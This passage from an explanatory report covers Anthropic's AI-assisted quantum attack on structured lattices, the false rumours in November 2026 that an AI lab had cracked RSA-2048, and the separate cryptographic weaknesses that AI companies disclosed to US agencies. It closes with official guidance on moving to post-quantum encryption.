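His verdict on the theory is a minority view among published comments. Kobeissi called the result "very significant", one of NPR's unnamed researchers said it was a surprise "as a theoretical matter", and Aaronson called it a huge development in cryptanalysis. The theorem matters to anyone designing the next standard, even if it doesn't affect people using the current one.

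Aaronson agrees that current encryption is in no imminent danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and systems based on Module-LWE are apparently not used alone. The protection comes from the huge constants. Using a second system doesn't help against this attack, because a quantum computer that could run it could also break the elliptic-curve method usually paired with ML-KEM.

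Aaronson writes that constants "can be and very often are improved", and the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 support him. They have fallen from about 20 million physical qubits to about 23,000, a factor of nearly 900, although much of this comes from assuming better hardware. An improvement of the same size would hardly affect the lattice attack, because dividing 2^1000 by 900 leaves about 2^990.

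To threaten ML-KEM-512, researchers would have to reduce the exponent itself. Claude's attack on HAWK cut the exponent for the largest version by 37%. Reducing an exponent of 1,000 to the 143 estimated above for the older attacks would take an 86% cut, and the real starting point is higher than 1,000. No published result comes close to this, but the HAWK attack shows that a week of work can reduce an exponent substantially.

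Anthropic said it had tested whether the method could become a practical threat to widely used systems and found that it could not. The company has an obvious interest in reassuring people, but its word isn't the only evidence. CIRG's members also tried to reduce the computation required and still ended up far above 2^1000. Neither attempt rules out a better algorithm, and CIRG's members had at most two weeks for theirs. According to Inquisitr, Politico wrote that Anthropic itself warned that the findings could lead to more destructive breakthroughs.

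CIRG's view is between Recht's dismissal and Aaronson's worry. It expects improvements soon but leaves open whether they will make practical systems easier to break. Even a very large improvement might not. For example, a new version of the algorithm that needed 2^500 operations to break ML-KEM-512 would be far faster than the present one, but an attacker would still do better with the older methods.

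The researchers NPR cited also said that if the attack ever became a threat, a relatively simple change to lattice-based methods could protect against it. NPR doesn't specify the change. Designers could, for example, raise the rank or switch to unstructured lattices. Either change would make the methods somewhat less efficient and would protect only data encrypted afterward.

The present algorithm will not help an eavesdropper who records traffic protected by ML-KEM now and tries to decrypt it later, even once large quantum computers exist, but a much better algorithm discovered in twenty years might make decryption possible. The possible improvements that concern Aaronson and CIRG therefore already matter for information that must stay secret that long, though nobody can yet estimate how likely they are. Aaronson thinks cryptography has entered "a period of enormous volatility" because AI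 is producing new mathematics so quickly.

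## How the results were disclosed, and the rumours that came first

Anthropic showed drafts of its papers to outside cryptographers on 16 November 2026 and published the papers on 30 November. The news stayed mostly private for ten days. Over the American Thanksgiving weekend, word spread that AI companies had made a discovery about encryption, and this soon turned into a rumour that one of them had broken RSA.

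### Who saw the drafts

The first date comes from CIRG's statement, which says Anthropic shared the results with several CIRG members that day. Recht writes that Anthropic employees also presented them on 16 November at a conference at MIT, to an audience of cryptographers and people from the cryptocurrency business. Other sources support part of his account. AIAIAI.FYI also reported a discussion at MIT, but described it as an invitation-only meeting, which sounds smaller than a conference. At least one cryptocurrency executive did know of the work early, since Aaronson counts Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the cryptocurrency Cardano, among "the many cryptographers briefed". But Recht names no source, and only his account gives the date of the presentation.

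US officials probably knew as well. Anthropic had sent advance copies of its HAWK and AES results to the US government and industry partners before releasing them in July. In November a US government source told *New Scientist* that the lattice work was theoretical. This suggests that the company had briefed officials again, but doesn't show when.

### From Thanksgiving to Sunday

On Thursday 26 November, Aaronson published a blog post whose title was one expletive written four times. According to Recht, the post described a dinner party where Aaronson and his friends read aloud the abstracts of new OpenAI papers in theoretical computer science. Aaronson also wrote that he was "virtually certain, from multiple reliable sources" that the AI labs were holding back "one or more bombshells" in cryptography.

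Aaronson didn't say which systems the bombshells concerned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, quotes another line from the post, which predicts that some of the algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems". Readers who combined the two remarks could easily conclude that a company already had a working attack. Mowshowitz thinks much of the early talk came from this misreading.

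By the next day, someone had posted on X that an AI company was rumoured to have cracked 2,048-bit RSA. That would have been far more serious than what Anthropic was preparing to announce, because anyone who could factor the 617-digit numbers in RSA-2048 keys on an ordinary computer could start working out private keys at once.

Aaronson tried to correct the story that afternoon in *Every call* (Aaronson, 2026), an imagined telephone conversation in which the writer of a financial newsletter interrupts his Thanksgiving dinner to ask about RSA. Aaronson tells the caller that he has specific information about a coming breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis, which "will not lead to imminent danger" for any system in use. He has also heard endless rumours about what else the labs might have, including attacks that would be dangerous if real. He has nothing specific to report about these rumours,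 but he takes them seriously because earlier rumours about the labs' mathematics had proved right, and because it would take astonishing luck for every current system to survive the new AI mathematicians unharmed.

So an accurate description of the result was public three days before the papers were. It had little effect, perhaps because it was written as a comic dialogue and its second half left the frightening possibility open.

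On Saturday *The Guardian* ran a story with a headline about "bombshell" revelations that could cause "global chaos". Otto notes in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (2026) that the newspaper also acknowledged that no company had confirmed any such work. Recht, who accuses the newspaper of parroting Aaronson, had posted a joke about complexity classes the same day and watched worried readers ask the chatbot Grok whether they were safe.

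Elon Musk joined in on Sunday. Recht writes that Musk endorsed the RSA rumour. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Musk said he too was hearing it "from a few people". He offered no evidence and named nobody, and those people may have been repeating what they had read on X since Friday.

### Why people believed it

The rumour was easier to believe in November 2026 than it would have been a year earlier. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article that listed recent events that made the rumour more plausible. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. An Anthropic engineer had used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number. Researchers at Google DeepMind had described two flaws that AI agents, under human supervision, had found in systems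 using 1,024-bit RSA.

None of these was a fast way to factor RSA-2048. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and knowing that it is true doesn't reveal the factors of a particular number. Claude's role in the 270-digit factorisation was to coordinate computing capacity for an existing method. A 270-digit number has about 900 bits, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes far more work. But the list did show that AI models could now settle famous mathematical questions, which was enough to make a break of RSA seem possible to most readers.

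The month had also been a bad one for computer security. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* that researchers using AI had found a critical flaw in the programming language Java less than two weeks earlier, and that the rush to install patches had caused widespread outages. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had already raised its threat assessment for computer systems to "tense to critical".

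On Monday morning the German agency announced that its experts were "intensively reviewing" the claim about RSA-2048. A security agency could hardly ignore such a claim, and the review was not evidence that it was true. But the headline of Tangermann's article presented the review, which the rumour itself had prompted, as a warning that RSA may have been cracked.

### The hashed title

By then Hoskinson had posted a cryptographic hash of the paper's title on X, which gave away more than he intended. He had wanted to be able to prove later that he knew about the paper, without revealing what it was.

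A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, which GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026) compares to a fingerprint. SHA-256, for example, always gives 64 characters, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string. Nobody knows how to compute the text from the string, or how to find two texts with the same string. Publishing a hash therefore commits the author to a text. When the author reveals the text, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the published hash, which confirms that the text hasn't changed.

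The commitment is only as secure as the hash function. An older function, SHA-1, has a weakness that lets someone prepare two different messages with the same fingerprint and later reveal whichever suits them.

Whether a hash also hides the text depends on the text as well as on the function. If someone posts the hash of either "heads" or "tails", anybody can hash both words and see which one matches. A longer text is safer only if it is hard to guess. A title with ten places where the wording could vary, and four plausible choices for each, would have 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) possible versions, which a laptop can hash in about a second.

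Michael DeBono guessed the paper's title by having two AI models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's own Fable, propose titles until one matched. Aaronson, who found the episode extremely amusing, describes the method as "basically just by guessing every plausible thing it could be". Lattice papers' titles are good targets for this method because they combine a small stock of technical terms in predictable ways. The title was sixteen words long and the guess had to be exact, so the match could not have been a coincidence.

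The standard precaution is to attach a long random string to the text before hashing it, and to publish the string later with the text. With 128 random bits attached, someone who guessed the right title would still need up to 2¹²⁸ attempts to confirm it. Hoskinson evidently skipped this step, since DeBono could check his guess.

The match proved which words Hoskinson had hashed, but not that the paper was correct or even existed. Specialists could still learn a good deal from the words, which described a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for the family of lattices that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, restricted to small rank. There was no mention of RSA or factoring.

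They also didn't indicate how much computation the attack would require, which Anthropic's published title makes clear with the word "galactic". Aaronson had to explain this himself when he discussed the recovered title.

### The release on 30 November

Reuters reported on Monday, citing anonymous sources, that Anthropic was planning an announcement about the security of post-quantum encryption. The sources did not say whether the finding posed an immediate threat or could easily be adapted for practical use. Tangermann noted that *Wired* had found documents already in circulation that pointed to lattices and suggested that the announcement had nothing to do with RSA.

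Aaronson published his post about the title shortly after noon in Texas. Anthropic released the four papers later that day, and CIRG published an assessment dated the same day.

The table compares the main claims of those five days with the papers.

| Claim | Where it appeared | What the papers contain |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies hold an unpublished result about breaking codes | Aaronson, 26 November | Four papers from Anthropic, including a new quantum attack |
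| An AI company has cracked RSA-2048 | post on X, 27 November; Musk, 29 November | Nothing of the kind |
| A theoretical breakthrough is coming that endangers no system in use | Aaronson, 27 November | An attack far slower than existing ones at the sizes in use |
| The discovery could cause "global chaos" | *The Guardian*, 28 November | No practical attack on any system in use |
| The result concerns lattices or post-quantum encryption | Reuters and *Wired*, 30 November | Correct |

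The people who had spoken to someone with knowledge of the work were mostly right, and the errors came in as others passed the story on. Anthropic did have an undisclosed result about encryption. People who heard only that much assumed it concerned RSA, perhaps because RSA is the best-known method of public-key encryption.

A paper about lattices can't show that nobody has a method for breaking RSA. It showed only that this was not the result Aaronson's sources had described. Mowshowitz reports that separate, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic led to official warnings in the first days of December, and that, as far as outsiders can tell, "cracked" is the wrong word for those findings too. Aaronson therefore had better reason not to dismiss the other rumours than it seemed on 30 November.

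Some of the coverage after the release erred in the other direction. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, reports that Ryan told *The Wall Street Journal* there is no way to check whether the weaknesses exist without a suitable quantum computer. Nobody can run the attack, but the claim is a theorem, and anyone can check its formal proof on an ordinary computer.

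### The review group

CIRG appeared in public during this period, when Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, shared a link to its website over the weekend. According to the home page, the group's purpose was to help people "navigate cryptanalytic advances" by advising on how to disclose a break, communicate with those affected, and plan for resilience. The page also linked to a "forthcoming statement", but the linked page was empty.

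This looked like confirmation to anyone who had spent two days reading about RSA, because eminent cryptographers had formed a group to manage the disclosure of a break, an Anthropic employee was pointing to the group, and it was about to announce something. On Sunday Weis wrote that CIRG was independent of his employer and that nobody should read his post as an announcement or a deliberate hint. Otto reported that day that the group had not said whether its work was connected with the rumours, and Anthropic did not answer his questions. CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* found no established connection and noted that the group's website named no algorithm and did not mention AI.

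CIRG's statement on Monday made clear that there was a connection. Several members had received the drafts two weeks earlier. Their silence was consistent with the embargo, but it would have been better to release the website and the statement together.

CIRG lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Fourteen work at American universities, among them Dan Boneh of Stanford and Nadia Heninger of the University of California, San Diego. Others work at universities and research institutes in Switzerland, Germany, France and Singapore. Some work in industry, at IBM Research and at QEDIT, a company that works on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing anything else. Justin Thaler, one of the academics, also lists an affiliation with the venture-capital firm a16z.

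The panel was very well qualified to judge these papers. Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky helped to introduce Ring-LWE, and one of the companion papers addresses a question that Noah Stephens-Davidowitz studied in 2015. The same expertise gives some members a stake in the answer. Lyubashevsky, for instance, helped design the schemes that became ML-KEM and ML-DSA. But the group's statement strongly recommends standardising alternatives built on diverse designs, even less efficient ones, which people protecting their own work would be unlikely to do.

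CIRG can advise but has no evident power to compel anyone, so its influence depends on companies choosing to share their results with it early. Otto noted that its website did not explain how it chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings, or whether it has any formal authority.

On the morning of the release, GeekRadar suggested that readers check the group's first statement for what it covers, when the finding applies and who needs to act on it. The statement is clear on these points. It names the two standards, specifies that the attack requires large-scale quantum computation and has an advantage only as the degree grows, and makes separate recommendations to organisations adopting the standards, to NIST and to AI companies.

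### The dispute over the embargo

Security researchers who find a flaw in a product often tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before they publish, a practice called responsible disclosure. Anthropic followed this practice with HAWK, giving the scheme's designers at least four weeks' notice.

Recht argues that the lattice papers needed no delay. Anthropic could have posted them online and boasted about them, he writes, and nothing would have happened. Instead, he says, the company and its "cryptographer friends" let rumours spread and caused unnecessary panic. He thinks a company that talks so much about safety and dangerous information should have known better.

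He is clearly right on one point. Nobody could have used the attack in November, however much computation it required, because nobody has a large quantum computer. There was also no patch to prepare, so the usual reason for an embargo, protecting users until a fix is ready, hardly applied.

Cryptographers had made a similar case in the spring, on a different question. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson had wondered whether quantum computing was nearing a point where researchers should keep some results to themselves. The specialists he most respected objected strongly, telling him that their field had decades of experience with the problem and that the answer was to publish. They said that if publication frightened people who still relied on vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

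Anthropic gave different kinds of reasons for delay. In its July account, the company wrote that it had consulted academics to confirm that its findings were valid and had discussed their implications with government and industry. For the lattice papers, the formal proofs already provided much of that confirmation. The implications were harder to work out, because a bank or a browser maker can't tell from a theorem about module lattices alone whether its keys are safe. CIRG could answer that question on the day of release because its members had seen the drafts.

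The preparation did some good, and Recht's claim that nothing would have happened without it is doubtful. Chen's mistaken attack of 2024 was published without such preparation and went unrefuted for eight days. This time even Aaronson, an expert on quantum algorithms, at first read too much into the title. Without an assessment to correct them, many less expert readers might well have concluded that ML-KEM was broken.

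Recht also accuses Anthropic of running a "scare campaign". Tangermann reports that the company's shares rose by more than 15% on the Monday, so it had something to gain from the excitement, but nothing published so far shows that it encouraged the RSA story. The first public hint came from Aaronson, and Weis tried to play down his own post. The evidence fits Recht's milder charge, that Anthropic let the rumours spread.

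Aaronson accepts that the result was important, but he doesn't understand why Anthropic didn't release the paper once the rumours began, since the result posed no imminent threat. By 26 November the reviewers had had the drafts for ten days. CIRG's assessment may not have been finished, since the page for it was still empty on Monday morning, but Anthropic could have issued a one-sentence statement on Friday, without the papers, saying that a theoretical result about lattices was coming and that it did not concern RSA. That would have given newspapers and security agencies reliable information to weigh against the rumour.

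Others blamed Aaronson. The *Financial Times* called his post "very annoying", and hundreds of people on social media accused him of irresponsible rumour-mongering. One demanded that his university dismiss him, and some of the abuse was antisemitic. Aaronson says in his defence that he refused to lie when readers of his blog asked him directly. But Recht quotes the sentence about bombshells as part of the original post. Aaronson could have included in that post, without harming his sources, the reassurance he published a day later.

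CIRG takes no position on the length of the embargo. Its members were party to it, so they would not be neutral judges anyway. The group welcomes such research by AI companies "with responsible disclosure of the results", and wants them to publish a record of what they tried and which systems they could not break.

If Anthropic and OpenAI had regularly reported how hard they had tried to factor large numbers and how far they had got, people would have had some basis for judging the story about RSA, and the weekend of 28 November might have been calmer. The negative findings that CIRG attributes to Anthropic cover only lattice systems, not RSA. Regular reporting would, however, make it harder to keep a serious weakness quiet, because a company that had found one would have to leave that system out of its reports, and people would notice the omission.

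## The separate weaknesses announced in December 2026

Before Anthropic published its lattice papers, it and OpenAI had each told the US government about other weaknesses in cryptography. Officials first made these public on 2 December, two days after the papers came out, without naming either company. The weaknesses are unrelated to the results in the lattice papers, though it was easy to assume that the officials meant those papers. The lattice papers concern the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The other weaknesses are in some of the cryptography now in use and do not affect those standards.

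### The warning of 2 December

Three US agencies issued a joint statement that Wednesday: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems. In the text the NSA published, the agencies wrote that American companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They called the companies "SI companies", because the Trump administration's term for advanced AI is "super intelligence".

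After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly, because the models are improving fast and criminals and foreign adversaries will inevitably use them too.

The agencies' reassurance excludes only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still hold if someone could use an attack today against a few targets, or if an attack might affect everybody in several years. The agencies haven't said whether they had either case in mind.

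The NSA sounded more worried in its own press release that day. It urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography and wrote that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". It added that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. A threat can be significant without being immediate, especially to secrets that must last for decades, but the release did not reconcile the two descriptions. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

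### Why the two events became confused

YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026) pointed out that neither document named a company or an affected algorithm, or described the findings. Readers therefore looked for a known discovery that matched, and the lattice result appeared to. It came from an American AI company, which had shared it with the government before publication. The phrase "currently in use" also fitted, since ML-KEM already protects most of the human traffic to Cloudflare's network.

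In *Feds*, a report that day for the news site The Record, Matishak and Martin (2026) wrote that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Anthropic's research. They noticed two signs that the agencies did not. The NSA had referred to companies in the plural, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, wrote that the NSA's push followed Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The order of events was correct, but the wording suggested that the disclosures had caused the push.

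Anyone who treated the two events as one would have found the advice baffling, because a company had reported a weakness in the mathematics of the post-quantum standards on Monday and the government told people on Wednesday to adopt them quickly. Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic's cryptography breakthrough*, described the announcements together for *Fortune* and asked readers whether they were confused. The mistake could also have done damage, because a manager who concluded that the new standards were unsafe and delayed adopting them would have kept relying on older cryptography, which may include whatever the companies had found to be weak.

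NIST's response on Thursday evening didn't clear this up. NIST (2026) mentioned "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA" together, then said it had assessed the research reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) notes that NIST named no algorithm and apparently left out the private disclosures. He thinks the assessment covers only the published lattice work.

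Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, made the clearest early correction. He wrote on X that his company had received a briefing and that the matter was "a big deal". According to YAC News, he also said the briefing was not about the lattice papers.

### The statement by Anthropic and OpenAI

The two companies confirmed this on Saturday 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each published. It said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the government, and that its 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries. They also said the weaknesses were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest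 on different mathematics. The Associated Press repeated the distinction that afternoon in a story ABC News ran as *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

The companies also wrote that the weaknesses lie in "the underlying mathematics and have always existed". Programmers can fix an error like November's Java flaw in the software that contains it, but a mathematical weakness is present in every correct version of a method. The usual remedies are larger keys, if those help enough, or a different method. Anyone with the right idea can find such a weakness, and somebody may have done so years ago. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, already knew, but only people with access to classified information could answer him.

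Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used only inside the companies, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies did not identify the affected cryptography or say how much weaker it is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, observed that the government has not explained whether the discoveries only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break a system completely. Johnson took "separately" to mean that both companies had independently discovered the same flaws, but the companies' wording would also fit two different sets of flaws. If both found the same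 flaws within a few months, a third laboratory could probably find them soon.

Outsiders have drawn inferences about the affected algorithms from a list of methods the NSA told operators to look for in their systems. Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed any of these inferences, and Matishak and Martin note that the NSA's guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened.

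### The two disclosures compared

| | Lattice papers | Weaknesses announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| First made public | 30 November, by Anthropic | 2 December, by US agencies |
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What is affected | Some problems on structured lattices, the kind behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography in use, not named; NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected |
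| Quantum computer needed | Yes, a large one | Not disclosed |
| Cost of an attack | Far more than 2^1000 quantum operations on the smallest standard versions | Not disclosed |
| What was published | Four papers with formal proofs | Short statements without technical detail |
| Who assessed them | CIRG and NIST | Three US agencies, in consultation with the companies |
| Officials' view of the urgency | NIST remains confident in its standards | No "immediate and widespread threat", but upgrade quickly |

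Outsiders can examine the lattice result, and named experts are free to discuss it. Five members of CIRG spoke to Shao. One, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, said the algorithm contains ideas that cryptographers had not known about and have only begun to understand. His colleague Vadim Lyubashevsky thought improvements were possible, but that it was too early to name any single breakthrough that would make the attack practical.

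No outsider can make a comparable judgement about the December weaknesses. The NSA listed them "alongside" its concerns about quantum computing, but no official has specified what kind of computer an attacker would need. The reassurances come from the agencies and the companies, which are not independent sources because the agencies consulted the companies. Both also have interests at stake. A panic about their models would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI commercially. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have reasons to keep a useful weakness quiet.

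Some experienced people outside the companies have also urged calm. Soghoian quotes a post by Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, who thinks people are reading too much into the advisories and calls the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. This offers limited reassurance while the relevant evidence is secret. But the official advice fits Joyce's reading, because the agencies are asking organisations to speed up a planned replacement and have not told anyone to switch off existing systems. Otto reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

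The case for secrecy is stronger here than for the lattice papers, because details of a weakness in deployed cryptography might help an attacker. But an embargo normally lasts only until a repair is ready, and replacing a cryptographic method across the internet takes years. Someone else may find the weakness before that work is finished.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will attempt something like the Year 2000 upgrades without the years of planning and testing, and take down important systems. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it publicly instead of the NSA, which is widely mistrusted. As he understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they talked. No independent group has been able to explain the December findings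 to the public the way CIRG explained the lattice papers.

### The NSA's pause on research

Later reports suggest that the government had known of this work for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 2026) reports that private talks with the AI companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. VandeHei writes that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The NSA then issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected. This haste may help explain why nobody had prepared a clear way to distinguish the warning from the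 lattice papers.

VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had done so at the NSA's request, in a report Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's cryptography research had almost stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been holding back since October. If so, either Claude found the lattice results before the pause or the pause did not cover them. Anthropic has not published the dates that would show which.

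The NSA is considering broader rules. The sources told Reuters that the rules could require people in the AI industry to hold US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and could limit what customers may do with commercial models. The NSA might also see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Mandatory clearances would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs.

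OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted a large role for the government. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called research into codebreaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. A day earlier, his company and Anthropic had warned against slowing such research. They pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These positions are compatible if the government controls only access to the results, but they are harder to reconcile with a pause in the research itself.

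Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the anonymous sources made a similar argument, saying that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. These arguments are weaker if, as the intelligence officials fear, foreign researchers would have to steal the results rather than reach them on their own, because a pause leaves less to steal.

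The proposed rules could also make outside review harder. The other source told Reuters that the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Several members of CIRG work outside the United States, and a company could not freely share its findings with them if the NSA first decided which to classify.

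## Advice to organisations moving to post-quantum encryption

Anthropic's papers lowered confidence in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but in the following days CIRG and the American, British and German authorities told organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, and most urged them to move faster.

An organisation that postpones the move keeps using RSA or elliptic curves. CIRG points out that a quantum attacker could break these with far fewer resources than the new algorithm needs. Breaking an RSA-2048 key takes an estimated 2^31 quantum operations, while ML-KEM-512 would withstand 2^1000.

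Delay also adds to the traffic that attackers can store and read later. Under a test proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, data is at risk if the years it must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the years until a large enough quantum computer exists. If a hospital must keep patient records private for 25 years and finishes its migration at the end of 2030, a record it sends in its last week on the old system must stay secret until 2055. A large enough quantum computer built before then could expose it. If the hospital finished two years earlier, attackers would have two fewer years of traffic to store and read later.

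On 1 December, *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that industry experts saw the lattice papers as a reason to speed up the move. The papers alone don't support that conclusion, because they make the new standards look slightly weaker and don't change the security of RSA. A better reason to hurry is that estimates of how large a quantum computer is needed to break RSA keep falling. Another is that AI companies have found weaknesses in some current cryptography that, according to Anthropic and OpenAI, do not affect the new standards.

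### CIRG and Trail of Bits

CIRG recommends that organisations adopting the NIST standards choose the highest security level each application can support. It doesn't give a reason, but its account of the algorithm suggests one. The new algorithm slows down sharply as blocks are added, and ML-KEM-1024 has four blocks where ML-KEM-768 has three. ML-KEM-1024 also has a larger safety margin against improvements in the older attacks. It would keep that margin even if someone found a way to remove the new algorithm's dependence on the number of blocks, although the benefit of the fourth block would shrink.

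The panel also encourages hybrids "based on different mathematical foundations" and systems that let operators replace one scheme quickly. It strongly recommends that NIST and other standards bodies prioritise more varied public-key systems, even if they are less efficient.

Ryan published the Trail of Bits advice a day later. He told operators whose systems already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now. He thinks an operator who rushes to replace keys or change a server's list of accepted methods is more likely to lose confidentiality through a mistake than through the new attack. For example, a hurried edit to that list might disable ML-KEM and leave connections protected only by X25519. In the long term, he wants operators to prepare for a new key size or algorithm in case standards bodies withdraw the current ones.

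Ryan told organisations still planning to adopt the standards to watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies. He expected that guidance to take weeks or months. CIRG had already told the same organisations to continue. NIST gave its view two days after Ryan wrote.

### The NSA and NIST

The NSA addressed its advisory of 2 December to the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which are the government's most sensitive classified and military networks. The agency warned that delay "exposes sensitive information, increases costs, and disrupts critical mission systems" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

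Otto lists several tasks that the advisory sets for operators. They should inventory their public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and check certificates, decide what to do about equipment they cannot update, and move to TLS 1.3. The move to TLS 1.3 comes early because internet standards define post-quantum key agreement only for that version.

The inventory should single out methods that the NSA does not approve, including DSA and EdDSA signatures, pairing-based cryptography, older Diffie-Hellman groups, and most elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA wants operators to remove these methods as well as find them. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, read this list as a clue to the undisclosed weaknesses. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less convinced, because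 earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. He adds that organisations don't have to settle this question to know what to do.

The NSA's list of approved algorithms is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA). For general use, version 2.0 allows only ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. The rule begins with purchases because a radio or satellite terminal may stay in service for decades, and replacing its hardware later would be expensive.

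In its statement of 3 December, NIST asked both the public and the private sector to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transitions, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also called on cryptographers, and on itself, to re-evaluate their projections, because AI is providing ever more capable tools for analysis. Current migration dates are based on such projections, so if NIST shortens its projections, the dates may have to change too.

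In a report of 27 October, NIST (2026) described the timelines and migration work for US federal agencies and suggested that companies use it for their own plans. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set the deadlines, but accounts of it differ. According to Otto, the order moved the deadline for the whole federal transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin report that 2035 is still the final date, and that the most important systems must change their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. On either account, agencies have about four years to replace key agreement in those systems.

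### Britain, Germany and France

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its tone within a day. At midday on 2 December, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, thought organisations should carry on with the existing timelines. Later that day, after the NSA's advisory, the NCSC called for "urgent action" in line with the same timelines.

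The target date did not move. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives it as 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work. The tone changed because of the separate discovery. Whitehouse told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was valid and that the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

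The NCSC's practical advice, which is more modest than its headline, is to adopt its recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and ask cloud providers about their plans. For a small company that rents all its computing, asking the provider may be most of the work, because the provider controls the software that makes the connections.

In *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026), Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended that companies, public authorities and other organisations move quickly and consistently to quantum-safe cryptography. The day before the NSA's warning, the German academics Müller-Quade, Jager and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Gerüchte um Verschlüsselung* that they saw no immediate danger from the lattice papers and considered existing recommendations valid for the time being. France's agency, ANSSI, had already set out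 its position in papers of January 2022 and December 2023, which appear in GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

### How much hurry

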